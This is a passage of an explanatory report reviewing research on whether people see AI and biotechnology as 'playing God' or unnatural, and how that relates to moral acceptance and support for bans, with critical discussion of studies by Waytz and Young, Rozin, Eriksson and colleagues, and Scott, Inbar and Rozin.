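The same paper contains the first systematic research on the question, in seven studies of American adults recruited online. In the first, 82 people rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures, such as human cloning, involved playing God. A separate group of 82 rated how morally acceptable the procedures were, so nobody's answers to one question could influence their answers to the other. The average ratings had a correlation of −0.50, meaning that procedures rated higher on playing God tended to be rated less acceptable.

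Although 164 people took part, the correlation was calculated from 19 pairs of averages, one pair for each procedure. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.78 to −0.06, so the link is probably real but could be anywhere from trivial to very strong. The correlation is also across procedures, so it doesn't show that the individuals who see cloning as playing God are the ones who condemn it.

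The second study did look at individuals. Waytz and Young asked 365 people to rate four practices on both questions. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in acceptability that goes with the "playing God" ratings:

| Practice | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Producing genetically modified organisms | −0.45 | 20% |
| Vaccinating children | −0.43 | 18% |
| Using drones that fire missiles autonomously | −0.25 | 6% |
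| Using technologies that contribute to climate change | −0.17 | 3% |

Drones are the closest thing to AI in these studies, and the link between seeing their use as "playing God" and opposing it is fairly weak. Perhaps people have so many other reasons to dislike or defend drone warfare that this objection makes little difference.

The wording may have inflated all four figures. The researchers defined playing God partly as interfering in matters beyond the "(appropriate) sphere of human influence", and anyone who agrees that a practice is inappropriate has already partly judged it wrong. The definition also combined pretending to be a deity with trying to control people or events, so a high rating could reflect several of the complaints described above.

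### Science funding and donations

Waytz and Young next wrote a scale to measure how averse a person is to playing God in general. It has seven statements, and people choose one of six answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In paraphrase, the statements are:

- It bothers me when humans try to take on God's role.
- Playing God is morally wrong.
- In some situations a higher power should have control, not humans.
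- Humans should be free to intervene in everything, even where God plays a role (scored in reverse).
- God should make decisions about life and death.
- A non-human authority should govern some areas.
- Some matters are beyond human influence.

When 304 people divided money among government agencies, those who scored one standard deviation higher on this scale gave the National Science Foundation 0.30 standard deviations less. Higher scorers gave more to the Department of Defense and the federal prisons, and scores had no clear link with funding for six other agencies, including the Department of Labor and the Library of Congress, so higher scorers were not hostile to government spending in general.

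The results were weaker when real money was involved. In the fourth study, 275 people could keep a 30-cent bonus or give some of it to stem cell research or to a charity that works against gun violence. More than half kept all 30 cents. People more averse to playing God gave less to stem cell research, but the coefficient was only −0.13, and leaving out 11 people with unusually large donations changes whether the result is statistically significant. The researchers had decided beforehand to keep such people in.

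In the fifth study, 306 people divided 30 cents between two organizations that fight vitamin A deficiency. One produces golden rice, which is genetically modified to supply the vitamin. Participants read that golden rice was the better solution and that Nobel laureates endorsed it. People with higher scores still leaned towards the other organization (−0.13 again), which suggests that a statement about benefits did not remove the objection. But dividing 30 cents of a researcher's money is very different from voting for a ban.

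### Newer and safer, but less acceptable

New procedures are often riskier than old ones, so dislike of novelty may just be caution. In their sixth pair of studies, Waytz and Young tried to separate the dislike of novelty from caution about risk. They told 494 people about an established scientific procedure with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. On average, people rated the new procedure higher than the old one on "playing God" (3.36 versus 3.09 on a seven-point scale) and lower on moral acceptability (5.08 versus 5.26).

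People therefore judged the safer procedure to be slightly worse. The gaps are small, at about 0.14 and 0.11 standard deviations of the ratings. (The paper's effect sizes of 0.42 and 0.32 are larger because it bases them on the differences between each person's two ratings.) People also rated both procedures well on the acceptable side of the scale. The researchers gave few details about either procedure, so participants might reasonably have suspected that the new one had undiscovered risks.

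A follow-up with 903 people makes simple caution a less likely explanation. Half compared an old and a new way of manipulating cells in the body, and their ratings followed the earlier pattern. The other half compared an old and a new way of sentencing drug offenders. For sentencing, novelty made no difference to "playing God" ratings, and people found the new practice more acceptable than the old one (4.96 against 4.70). Waytz and Young conclude that novelty counts against an intervention mainly where people think something other than humans should be in charge.

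### The final experiment

In the last study, which was preregistered, the researchers randomly assigned 890 people to write about a time they had played God, a time someone they knew had done so, or a time they had cooked a meal. Everyone then rated how acceptable they found the 19 procedures from the first study. Ratings averaged 4.06 and 4.04 in the two "playing God" groups and 3.82 in the meal group. The combined effect was small (d = 0.20).

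Waytz and Young take this as evidence that seeing an act of playing God as less novel makes people more accepting of science, and that aversion to playing God helps cause moral judgements. But they left out everyone who said they couldn't think of an example, which reduced the sample from 890 to 743. The meal group still had 318 people, more than a third of the original sample, so nearly all of the 147 exclusions must have come from the other two groups, roughly a quarter of the people in them. People who can't recall anyone playing God may also differ in their views on cloning, and removing them undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. The researchers checked and found that the uneven numbers did not account for the result, though unmeasured differences could remain.

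The examples people wrote also make the effect hard to interpret. One person remembered deciding as a child which garden bugs to kill, another had given birth, and another had run a small business. Writing such examples may have made participants more relaxed about playing God, or they may just have started to use the phrase for more ordinary things. Remembering an example of one's own is also quite different from reading an accusation that scientists are playing God, so the experiment doesn't show how that accusation would affect public opinion.

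### How much of this is about God?

Waytz and Young claim that aversion to playing God is distinct from being religious. When they adjusted their analyses for politics, religiosity and belief in God, most of the links remained, though the golden rice result was no longer statistically significant. However, four of the seven statements in their scale mention God, and a fifth mentions a higher power. An atheist who is deeply uneasy about cloning may score low because she won't agree with statements about God.

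Adjusting for religiosity also can't show where the aversion came from. Suppose a woman opposes gene editing because her church teaches that only God may design human beings. She will be more averse to playing God, and more opposed to gene editing, than equally devout people who never absorbed the lesson. Aversion will therefore still predict opposition after the adjustment, even though hers came from religion. The results do support the claim that religiosity can't replace the scale as a predictor.

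In Nautilus' *Human Exceptionalism Stifles Progress*, the psychologist Lombrozo describes two national samples that Waytz and Young analysed, in which 35% to 49% of people who did not believe in God still agreed that humans should respect nature because God created it. But such people made up only 2% to 3% of about 2,800 respondents, or roughly 55 to 85 people, and some of them probably agreed about respecting nature and overlooked the reason.

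Belief in God matters more to European opinion on synthetic biology, the design of new organisms or biological parts. In *Playing God or just unnatural?*, Dragojlovic and Einsiedel (2013) analysed a 2010 survey of people in 32 European countries, almost certainly the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, which covered 30,800 people. They argue that belief increases disapproval in two ways. It seems to make weak believers think of genetic manipulation as interfering with nature. Strong believers also seem to object that creating new kinds of organism is God's prerogative.

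These findings are consistent with the American ones if religion is one of several sources of the objection. The survey captured opinion at only one point in time, so the two routes are an interpretation of correlations, but the distinction matters for AI. A weak believer's objection depends on whether AI seems to interfere with nature, and software may not. A strong believer who thinks only God creates minds has a reason to oppose conscious AI however natural or familiar it seems.

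### Sunstein's moral heuristic

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests that "do not play God" is a moral heuristic, a rule of thumb that people use in place of a full moral judgement. Different societies apply it to different things, and a secular society may prefer the version "do not tamper with nature". According to Lombrozo, such a rule could be useful because people who meddle in a complicated, high-stakes system usually can't foresee the results, so leaving it alone is often wise. The rule goes wrong when people apply it to something that scientists understand well. In 1978, for instance, critics denounced the first birth by in vitro fertilization (IVF) as playing God, and more than eight million such babies had been born by 2019.

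This account works well for the complaint about hubris, and it allows for cases where the rule is right. Developers may, for example, understand a frontier AI system much less well than doctors understood IVF after its first few thousand births. The account works less well for people who think God forbids the act. They don't use their rule to predict harm, so eight million healthy babies don't show that it gave the wrong answer. Calling the rule a heuristic assumes that the correct answer depends on something else, usually consequences, which they dispute.

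Lombrozo also considers another explanation, that people resist being treated as just one more object for science to explain and alter. In her research with Sara Gottlieb, people readily accepted that science might one day fully explain depth perception, but they were less comfortable with the idea that it might fully explain altruism or romantic love. If this resistance is the reason, people should object more to an AI that seems to love than to one that recognizes road signs, even if nobody mentions God.

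### Measurements for AI

Hardly anyone has asked the public whether building AI, or a conscious machine, is playing God. Around the beginning of June 2026, for example, YouGov (2026) asked Americans about five statements on AI, including two it had adapted from Pope Leo XIV, but none was about playing God.

The most direct research is *God or the Machine?* (2026), which reports two surveys. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. The other survey asked 411 religious Americans how much of a threat they considered AI, and tested whether aversion to playing God, belief that God created humans in his image, or moral progressivism might explain a link with religiosity. More religious people again had more negative attitudes, and the paper suggests that social identity and moral attitudes to interfering with nature may help explain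 why.

This is better evidence of a religious gap on AI than the older American surveys provide, and the gap is in the direction we would expect from biotechnology. But someone can be averse to playing God in general without believing that AI developers are doing it, and can feel threatened by AI without wanting the government to ban it. The American sample also had no non-religious people for comparison.

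*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public about AI that is conscious, in the sense of having experiences of its own. More religious members of the public were more likely to support regulating such systems now and to support banning them. More religious researchers, however, were more likely to agree that governments should encourage their development. Religious AI researchers are an unusual group, since people who thought the work sinful may have chosen other careers. Still, the contrast suggests that faith does not commit people to one view of conscious machines, much as the theologians of 1982 did not condemn gene splicing.

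The public result is consistent with religious people believing that only God has the right to make a mind, but the survey did not ask for their reasons. Religious people can also be both wary of AI and open to it. Zheng and colleagues treat this as an asymmetry to explain rather than a contradiction, and point to the popularity of religious chatbots.

A pollster could test this directly and inexpensively by asking the same people how far a medical chatbot, an autonomous weapon, a conscious machine and a superintelligence each involve playing God, and then which of them the government should ban. To separate the four complaints, the pollster could ask whether people would still object if the system were proven safe, if a human made every final decision, or if an elected body controlled it.

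### What happens as AI becomes familiar?

If novelty contributes to the objection, people should be less inclined to see a use of AI as playing God once it is familiar. This seems to have happened with IVF. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* provides a hint of the same pattern for AI, since members of the public who used generative AI more were less supportive of discouraging or banning AI with subjective experience. But people who like AI also use it more, so their attitudes may have come first.

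The novelty studies suggest that familiarity alone would have a small effect. Participants rated the new procedure 3.6 points higher than the old one for novelty, on a seven-point scale, but only 0.27 points higher for playing God. If AI followed the same pattern, going from very new to very established would barely change its average rating for playing God. Vaccination also suggests that the objection may not disappear. It is about as established as a medical technology can be, yet people who saw it as playing God were still much more likely to think it wrong.

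The effect of novelty may also differ between uses. People didn't see a new way of sentencing offenders as any closer to playing God than an old one, so a new AI tool for courts or tax offices may not provoke this objection. Building something that seems to have a mind is more like the scientific cases, so novelty should matter most there.

New kinds of AI also keep appearing, so people may stop saying that building chatbots is playing God and start saying it about machines that appear conscious. A poll about "AI" could then show steady opposition even though people were objecting to a different technology. Even if fewer people raised the objection, support for restrictions would not necessarily fall. In Navigator Research's polls, support for more regulation rose during 2026, while Americans were presumably growing more used to AI.

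## How much does seeing a technology as unnatural count against it?

People who never mention God may still object that a technology is unnatural. This objection is common in arguments about food and medicine. The uses of AI that Americans most often call unnatural are also among those they find least acceptable. The separate effect of seeing a technology as unnatural is harder to establish, because the word has several meanings and people may apply it to anything they already dislike.

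### What people mean by "natural"

In the European Commission's 2010 survey on biotechnology, most respondents agreed that GM food was "fundamentally unnatural". Their answers don't show what they meant by "unnatural", since farmers had been changing crops for thousands of years before anyone modified a gene.

The psychologist Paul Rozin asked American college students and potential jurors in Philadelphia to rate how natural various things were before and after someone altered them. In *The Meaning of “Natural”* (2005), he concluded that the history of a thing's processing matters more than its contents in how natural people consider it. Participants thought a cocker spaniel was only modestly less natural than a wolf, although breeders had changed it enormously. Inserting a single gene made a plant or animal seem far less natural, and it made little difference whether the gene came from the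 same species or a different kingdom of life.

Rozin tested the idea more directly on travellers at Philadelphia's main train station. He asked 97 of them about spring water and 99 about tomato paste, using scales from 0 to 100. In some versions, a producer removed minerals from the water and then put them back, or added sugar to the paste and then took it out. The final products were chemically identical to the originals, but travellers rated the water about 30 points less natural and the paste about 20 points less natural.

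Acceptability fell by only 6 to 8 points for the water, compared with about 15 for the paste, even though the water lost more of its naturalness. People can evidently consider a product much less natural and mind only slightly, and how much they mind depends on the product.

People may prefer natural things for practical reasons, such as the belief that natural food is healthier or better for the environment, or because they think natural things are better in themselves. Americans usually give practical reasons, but when Rozin and his colleagues told them that the natural and artificial versions were chemically identical, most of the preference remained. Many people then admitted that they thought natural was "just better".

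*People overwhelmingly choose “natural” products, from chocolate to drugs* (Dolan, 2024) describes research in which the preference also influenced actual decisions, including some that carried a risk, such as taking a drug.

### Five ideas behind the word

The most thorough attempt to sort out the meanings is the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Ideas about naturalness in public and political debates* (2015). The Council, an independent British body, reviewed 20 years of media articles, parliamentary debates and reports by campaigners and scientists. It also consulted experts and members of the public, and even appointed a resident poet. It found five broad views of naturalness:

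- Naturalness has no strong link with value.
- Nature has a kind of wisdom, so people should rely on evolved processes and interfere with them only at some risk.
- Living things have natural purposes, which determine what is good for them.
- Some technologies provoke disgust or seem monstrous.
- Some technologies distort God's creation or go against his will.

A mother who objects that a robot nanny is unnatural may think that babies evolved to need human faces, that raising children is part of what parents are for, or that God entrusted children to people. She may also just find the robot creepy. Research on child development could support or undermine the claim about human faces but would have little bearing on whether God entrusted children to people.

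In the Nuffield Council's sources, "natural" was more common than "unnatural". Writers usually used "natural" neutrally, as in "natural gas", but often used "unnatural" to mean that something was bad. Organizations representing scientists hardly ever used either word to express approval or disapproval. The negative use of "unnatural" complicates survey research, because a respondent who calls a technology unnatural may already be criticizing it.

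### Does unnatural mean wrong?

The usual philosophical objection is that many natural things, such as earthquakes and diseases, are bad, and many unnatural things, such as medicine, are good. It is also hard to define what counts as unnatural. As the President's Commission found with "interfering with nature," a strict definition makes even cooking and writing unnatural, while a loose one makes nothing unnatural. So even if everyone agreed that an AI companion was unnatural, anyone who thought it wrong would still have to explain why.

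One reply is that people who call a technology unnatural often do have a reason. The Nuffield Council calls such terms "placeholders" for other values or concerns, including unease that people find hard to explain. With AI, the concern might be control or authenticity. Someone who says it is unnatural for software to decide asylum cases may mean that no human is in charge, and someone who says the same of a chatbot's affection may mean that it is fake. The concern might also be respect. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement as an attempt to remake nature to suit our own purposes, and people could object similarly to building a digital replica of a dead relative.

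This reply makes the objection more reasonable but changes what would satisfy the objector. If "unnatural" means a lack of human control, a rule requiring a human to make each asylum decision should be enough. A worry about counterfeit affection is harder to address, since most users already know what a label saying "this is a machine" would tell them.

Some people reject the demand that intuitions be explained. MercatorNet's *Upsetting the balance of nature* criticizes the Nuffield review as an attempt to "deconstruct and then to outlaw" what the American bioethicist Leon Kass called the wisdom of repugnance. Kass argued that revulsion can reveal a wrong that people can't put into words.

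The Nuffield Council advised organizations, policy-makers and journalists not to use words like "unnatural" without conveying the values behind them, and it asked individuals only to be aware that others may mean different things by them. "Outlaw" is too strong a word for this, but the critic has a point, because the advice favours people who are good at giving reasons. Relying on repugnance is a problem because people once condemned as unnatural some things that now seem normal, and the feeling itself gave them no way to tell which objections would last. Repugnance may be a good reason to look for a wrong, but it is weak evidence that there is one.

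### One hundred uses of AI

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, measured how perceptions of unnaturalness relate to acceptance across a wide range of cases. In a pilot study, 120 Americans considered 88 uses of AI and 12 qualities that might matter morally. The researchers kept the five qualities that best predicted acceptability: whether a use is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural or reduces accountability.

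For the main study, they recruited 600 Americans, matched to the population on sex, age and political affiliation, and kept 589 after removing careless respondents and suspected bots. They wrote a list of 100 uses, half personal and half organizational. Each participant saw 12 from one half, chosen at random, so about 70 people judged each use. Participants reported their experience with each use, ticked whichever of the five qualities applied, and then rated the use from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

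The table shows the average rating for eight of the uses, with the share of people who ticked three of the qualities.

| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Creates benefit | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 8% | 62% |
| A romantic relationship with an AI robot | 1.89 | 42% | 11% | 97% |
| An AI version of yourself for after your death | 2.42 | 30% | 20% | 92% |
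| Relying on AI for spiritual guidance | 3.03 | 33% | 27% | 73% |
| Letting AI drive a car with nobody on board | 3.43 | 94% | 35% | 28% |
| Relying on AI for emotional support in a crisis | 4.25 | 37% | 62% | 58% |
| Using AI to discover drugs | 4.89 | 42% | 57% | 14% |
| Thanking an AI assistant | 6.01 | 0% | 60% | 19% |

Risk alone doesn't explain these ratings. Equal shares of people considered robot romance and drug discovery risky, but the average ratings for the two were three points apart. People were also slightly more accepting of an empty car driving itself than of spiritual guidance from AI, although nearly three times as many called the car risky.

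Americans mostly called AI unnatural when its use involved love, sex, birth, death, childcare or the body. Only 7% said so about letting it manage their personal finances and 10% about following its dietary advice without asking a professional, so they don't seem to find AI unnatural in general. This pattern suggests that when people call AI unnatural, they often mean that it is taking the place of another person.

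Purpose makes a difference too. Merging with AI to regain abilities lost through injury or illness seemed unnatural to 44%, compared with 64% for merging with it to become cleverer. Participants rated the medical use more acceptable on average (4.36 versus 2.70), but they also saw more benefit and less risk in it, so naturalness doesn't explain the whole gap in acceptability.

### How well do the five qualities predict acceptance?

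Eriksson and colleagues tested whether the five qualities could predict acceptability by fitting a model to 99 of the uses, predicting the average rating of the remaining one, and repeating this for all 100. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variance in average acceptability across uses, compared with 69.6% when the model included only risk and benefit.

The gap of about 22 percentage points is what dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability together add to a model that already includes risk and benefit, so it doesn't measure the effect of unnaturalness alone. It may also understate the role of unnaturalness. People tended to see less benefit in uses they considered unnatural (a correlation of −0.62 across the 100 uses), so a model with only risk and benefit would already capture some of the effect of unnaturalness.

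The researchers also fitted separate models for 40 personal uses, 40 organizational uses and 20 ways of treating AI systems themselves, such as insulting them or shutting them down:

| Model | Starting value | Unnaturalness | Dishonesty | Risk | Reduced accountability | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 3.90 | −1.59 | −1.16 | −1.04 | −0.11 | +2.72 |
| Organizational | 5.92 | −2.62 | −2.27 | −1.64 | −0.99 | +1.05 |
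| Treatment of AI | 6.44 | −2.74 | −2.73 | −2.01 | −0.81 | +0.26 |

Each coefficient is the change in predicted acceptability when the share of people who tick that quality rises from 0% to 100% and the other shares stay the same. For an organizational use, the prediction falls by about 0.26 points if 10 more people in every 100 call it unnatural. Unnaturalness has a clear negative coefficient in all three models. Four of the 15 coefficients can't be distinguished from zero: benefit in the models for organizational uses and the treatment of AI, and reduced accountability in the models for personal uses and the treatment of AI.

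Here is an invented example. An organization wants to use an AI system that half of the public considers risky and half considers beneficial. Suppose 10% think it dishonest, 40% think it reduces accountability and 20% think it unnatural. The predicted acceptability is:

5.92 − (1.64 × 0.5) + (1.05 × 0.5) − (2.27 × 0.1) − (2.62 × 0.2) − (0.99 × 0.4) ≈ 4.5

If 60% think it unnatural and nothing else changes, the prediction becomes:

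4.48 − (2.62 × 0.4) ≈ 3.4

The use has gone from slightly acceptable to slightly unacceptable, since 4 is the neutral point. To offset this, the share of people who see a benefit would have to rise by 100 percentage points, which is impossible when half already see one. For a personal use, the same rise in unnaturalness would lower the prediction by only 0.64, and a rise of 23 percentage points in perceived benefit would offset it.

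One plausible reason for this difference is that participants ticked whether a use creates benefit "to someone". People who use AI in their private lives usually benefit themselves, but when a company uses it, the benefit may go to the company. For example, 63% saw a benefit in replacing a worker with a more efficient AI, yet the average rating was 3.68. Each model is based on only 20 or 40 uses, so the differences between the models are imprecise.

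The formula also shows where unnaturalness matters most among the real cases. For robot romance, it predicts a rating of 1.91, close to the actual 1.89. If nobody had called robot romance unnatural, the predicted rating would be 3.45, so unnaturalness accounts for most of the hostility in this model. The rating would still be below neutral because so few people saw any benefit. Under the same assumption, the predicted rating for letting AI set criminal sentences without human review would rise from 1.83 to 3.14.

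The results for the treatment of AI are harder to interpret. People approved of thanking an assistant, but they also found it fairly acceptable (5.24) for an organization to shut down a system that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing. A rule requiring employees to be courteous to AI seemed unnatural to 65%, a larger share than for letting AI launch nuclear bombs, yet the rule scored 4.45 for acceptability. People may have used "unnatural" here to mean little more than "odd".

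### How far can we trust the 91%?

The 91.4% refers to averages, which hide a great deal of disagreement. Differences between uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings. The rest came from differences between people, their particular reactions to particular uses, and chance. A model that predicts the averages would therefore explain only about a third of the variation in what individuals say:

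0.914 × 36.7% ≈ 34%

For example, using AI to predict and prevent crimes had an average rating of 4.00. That average could have come from everyone being indifferent, or from half being strongly in favour and half strongly against, and the difference would matter to a politician considering a ban.

Another problem is that the same people ticked the qualities and then rated acceptability a few minutes later. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot teacher may tick every bad quality on the list. Waytz and Young avoided this in their first study by asking separate groups about playing God and about acceptability.

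Eriksson and colleagues checked whether people had simply ticked all the bad qualities for uses they disliked. If they had, the qualities should have been closely related, but the average correlation between them, ignoring sign, was only 0.26. People who accepted a use and people who rejected it also broadly agreed on which uses were more unnatural than others (a correlation of 0.55), though they agreed much less about which were beneficial (0.20).

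The strictest check gave equal weight to people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, so a use couldn't score high on unnaturalness just because many people disliked it. Suppose 60 people reject a robot teacher and 10 accept it, and 70% of those who reject it and 30% of those who accept it call it unnatural. The overall share who call it unnatural is 64%, because most of the people rating it reject it. The stricter measure averages 70% and 30% to get 50%. If 10 people rejected the robot and 60 accepted it, with the same percentages in each group, the overall share would fall to 36%, but the stricter measure would still be 50%.

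On this measure the five qualities explained 46.6% of the variance in acceptability, about half the headline figure and slightly below the researchers' 50% target for the ordinary measure. This check is probably too harsh. If seeing something as unnatural really does make people reject it, treating the two groups equally removes some of the real effect along with the bias. Some groups were also tiny, which makes their percentages unreliable. Very few people, for example, presumably approved of letting AI launch nuclear weapons. The true figure is probably between 46.6% and 91.4%, and the stricter result doesn't separate unnaturalness from the other four qualities.

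The study is also limited as evidence about support for AI restrictions. People can rate something unacceptable without wanting a law against it, as many would with adultery. The list also leaves out building a superintelligence, though it includes many sensitive uses.

### A German study in which risk and benefit are enough

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, seemed to reach a different conclusion. They gave 1,100 Germans short statements about what AI might do in the next decade, such as "AI raises living standards". Each person rated 15 of 71 statements on six-point scales for likelihood, risk, usefulness and how positive or negative it was overall. Ratings of risk and usefulness explained about 96% of the variance in the average overall evaluations, and usefulness had the larger weight.

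Unnaturalness could matter even if two qualities can explain nearly everything, because Brauner and colleagues didn't ask about it, and any effect it had would have shown up in the ratings they did collect. The statement that AI creates valuable works of art may be an example. Germans rated it among the safest and least useful on the list. Some may have meant that the world has enough art, but others may have felt that art made by a machine isn't really art and could express that only by rating it useless.

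The questions also made a close match likely, because "useful" and "positive" are similar judgements. Their averages correlated at 0.90. In the American study, by contrast, people could say that a use benefits someone and still condemn it.

Another explanation, according to Eriksson and colleagues, is that the German statements mostly described capabilities and outcomes, while their own described human decisions. Questions about dishonesty and accountability make sense for a company's decision but hardly apply to whether AI will be humorous. The two studies also took place in different countries, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most.

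The studies may therefore agree more than their percentages suggest. Unnaturalness could count against a technology directly, and could also make it seem less useful or more dangerous. Telling people about a technology's benefits would probably raise support more if they doubted only its usefulness. But the practical doubts people express may not be their only ones. Many of Rozin's participants gave practical reasons for preferring natural products and kept the preference when those reasons no longer applied.

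### Does experience make people more accepting?

If AI seems unnatural partly because it is unfamiliar, people should accept more of it as they gain experience. Eriksson and colleagues predicted this and found a correlation of 0.22 between general experience with AI and acceptance, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation between people. Experience with a *particular* use correlated more strongly with acceptance for personal uses (typically 0.34), but not for organizational ones (0.21). People with more experience of a use tended to see it as more beneficial and as less risky, dishonest and unnatural.

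As with attitudes to conscious AI, acceptance may come before use, since a man who finds robot romance repulsive is unlikely to try it. The organizational result is a little more persuasive because employees and customers often have no say in whether they deal with AI. But people who are comfortable with technology may choose jobs that involve more of it.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked participants to talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, and 992 completed the study. Afterwards, participants found it more acceptable for people to seek advice (an average increase of 0.17 points), care (0.45) and friendship (0.47) from chatbots. The largest increase, 0.74 points, was for sharing intimate information.

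Friendship with a machine is close to the kind of use that Americans often call unnatural, yet attitudes changed within a week. However, Akbulut and colleagues had every participant talk to a chatbot and randomly varied only whether and how it used personal information, so they had no comparison group to show whether attitudes would have changed without a chatbot. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected, and about a tenth of those who started dropped out, perhaps including some who disliked the experience. The results are consistent with familiarity making people more accepting, but they don't prove it.

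Wider use of AI has not made Americans as a whole less worried about it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, though a change in the question may account for some of this. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 52% in both 2023 and 2026 and barely changed in between. It had been 37% in 2021.

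Young adults are the clearest exception to the idea that using AI leads people to approve of it. They use AI more than older people, but concern among those under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. In Switzerland, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked about the use of AI in seven kinds of decision before and after ChatGPT's release, first in early 2022 and then, with a new sample, in summer 2023. Acceptance fell for four of the seven, and the share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%.

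These trends don't contradict the finding that experienced people are more accepting. Imagine that 20% of a population uses AI, and that 60% of users and 40% of non-users approve of it. Overall approval is 44%. A few years later half the population uses AI, but bad news has lowered approval by 10 points in both groups:

(0.5 × 50%) + (0.5 × 30%) = 40%

Users are still 20 points more approving than non-users, and there are far more of them, yet overall approval has fallen.

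Concern can also grow for reasons unrelated to naturalness. McClain and Park found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Someone who chats to an AI every day and finds it normal may fear it more because she has seen how much of her work it can do.

### Is GM food a fair guide to AI?

Rozin found that contact with something unnatural makes a thing seem less natural, much as a cockroach can spoil a drink even after someone has removed it. This would understandably make people uneasy about GM food, since they put it in their bodies. Asking a chatbot to organize a budget involves no such contact. AI implants are more like GM food in this respect, and 87% of Americans in the study by Eriksson and colleagues thought it unnatural to make a pet more intelligent by merging it with AI.

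Shoppers can also compare a GM tomato with an ordinary one, whereas the natural alternative to a chatbot or other AI is usually a person doing the same thing. That may be why a robot midwife seems much more unnatural than an automated investor, even though the software in both is equally artificial.

AI also differs from GM crops in how it benefits users. The first GM crops mainly helped farmers, so shoppers had little reason to overlook their doubts, whereas AI users can often see what they gain. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of American adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% thought chatbots hurt it. Since perceived benefit matters so much for personal uses, many people may tolerate a chatbot that seems somewhat unnatural, even if they wouldn't tolerate a GM tomato that did.

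GM food helps separate objections about naturalness from religious ones. *Uniquely disgusting?* (Chinn and Hasell, 2021) reviews research showing that neither religious nor political views predict whether Americans think GM food is safe, and notes that major religious leaders don't appear to have taken positions on it. It also reports that the public knows little about GM food and that greater knowledge has no consistent link with approval. So an objection to unnatural products can spread widely without churches or parties promoting it, and education may not remove it.

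Chinn and Hasell also asked 73 people, mostly students, about restrictions on GM food. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), support averaged 4.11 for mandatory labels and 2.23 for a ban on growing GM crops. They were more willing to ban chemical pesticides (3.10), which they considered riskier. The sample is too small and too young to represent Americans. But if attitudes to AI are similar, many people who find AI companions unnatural would want them to be labeled but would oppose a ban.

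## Is some opposition indifferent to risks and benefits?

Chinn and Hasell's participants leaned against a ban on growing GM crops. But in a larger and more representative American survey, nearly half of respondents said that genetic engineering of plants and animals should be prohibited however great the benefits. Psychologists call this consequence-insensitive (or sometimes absolute) opposition, because people say they would keep it whatever the risks and benefits. If they mean it, proof that a technology is safe won't win them over. Researchers have argued since 2016 about whether people mean it, and the same question now arises about AI.

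### The American survey

The survey comes from Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*. In the summer of 2013 they recruited 1,022 US adults, matched to the population on age, gender and income, and kept the 859 who passed two attention checks. (One check asked whether people would rather eat a piece of fruit than a piece of paper.) Participants agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. In paraphrase, except for the quoted words, these were:

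- I do not oppose this.
- It should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".
- Allowing a little of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much.
- It would be wrong even in a country where nobody thought so.

The researchers used the first two statements to sort people. Someone who opposed genetic engineering and agreed with the second statement counted as consequence-insensitive. They set aside 56 people who contradicted themselves by saying both that they did not oppose it and that it should be prohibited. Of the other 803, 515 (64%) were opposed, and 366 of those opponents (71%) were consequence-insensitive. As a share of everyone, that is:

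366 / 803 ≈ 46%

Careless answers probably don't explain the result. Someone who answers the first two statements at random is equally likely to land in any of four groups, one of which is made up of people who contradict themselves. If all 56 people in that group answered at random, each of the other groups should also contain about 56 random responders. Removing them would leave 310 consequence-insensitive opponents out of 403 and raise their share to 77%.

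The wording of the statements matters more. They covered both animals and plants, so someone happy to eat GM maize but horrified by GM pigs had to give one answer for both. Respondents could also only agree or disagree, so they couldn't answer "prohibited unless the benefits are enormous".

The third and fourth statements measure other features that psychologists associate with protected values. People who agree with the third are insensitive to quantity, and people who agree with the fourth think the rule applies everywhere. Four-fifths of participants gave the same answer to the second, third and fourth statements, so these features were usually correlated.

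### Disgust

Scott and colleagues suspected that much of this opposition comes from disgust. They described people eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and asked participants to rate how disgusted and how angry each scene made them, from 1 to 9. Consequence-insensitive opponents averaged 5.48 for disgust, compared with 4.42 for other opponents and 2.62 for supporters. Anger helped to distinguish opponents from supporters, but only disgust distinguished consequence-insensitive opponents from other opponents.

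To test whether people feel disgust at anything they strongly condemn, the researchers asked the same questions about fishing in a way that kills dolphins. Even more people (72%) wanted to prohibit this whatever the benefits, but anger, not disgust, distinguished them from other opponents. The researchers concluded that disgust is specially connected to GM food, perhaps because food enters the body and the modification seems unnatural or contaminating.

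Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions, such as a ban on all sales of GM food. After adjusting for perceived risks and benefits, political orientation, religiosity, trust in institutions and other traits, a one standard deviation increase in disgust was associated with a 0.14 standard deviation increase in support for restrictions, compared with 0.53 for perceived risk. Religiosity and political orientation had no clear effect. Scott and colleagues suspect that people on the left and right both value nature, those on the left because they feel connected to it and those on the right because they feel responsible for God's creation.

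### Does perceived harm explain it better?

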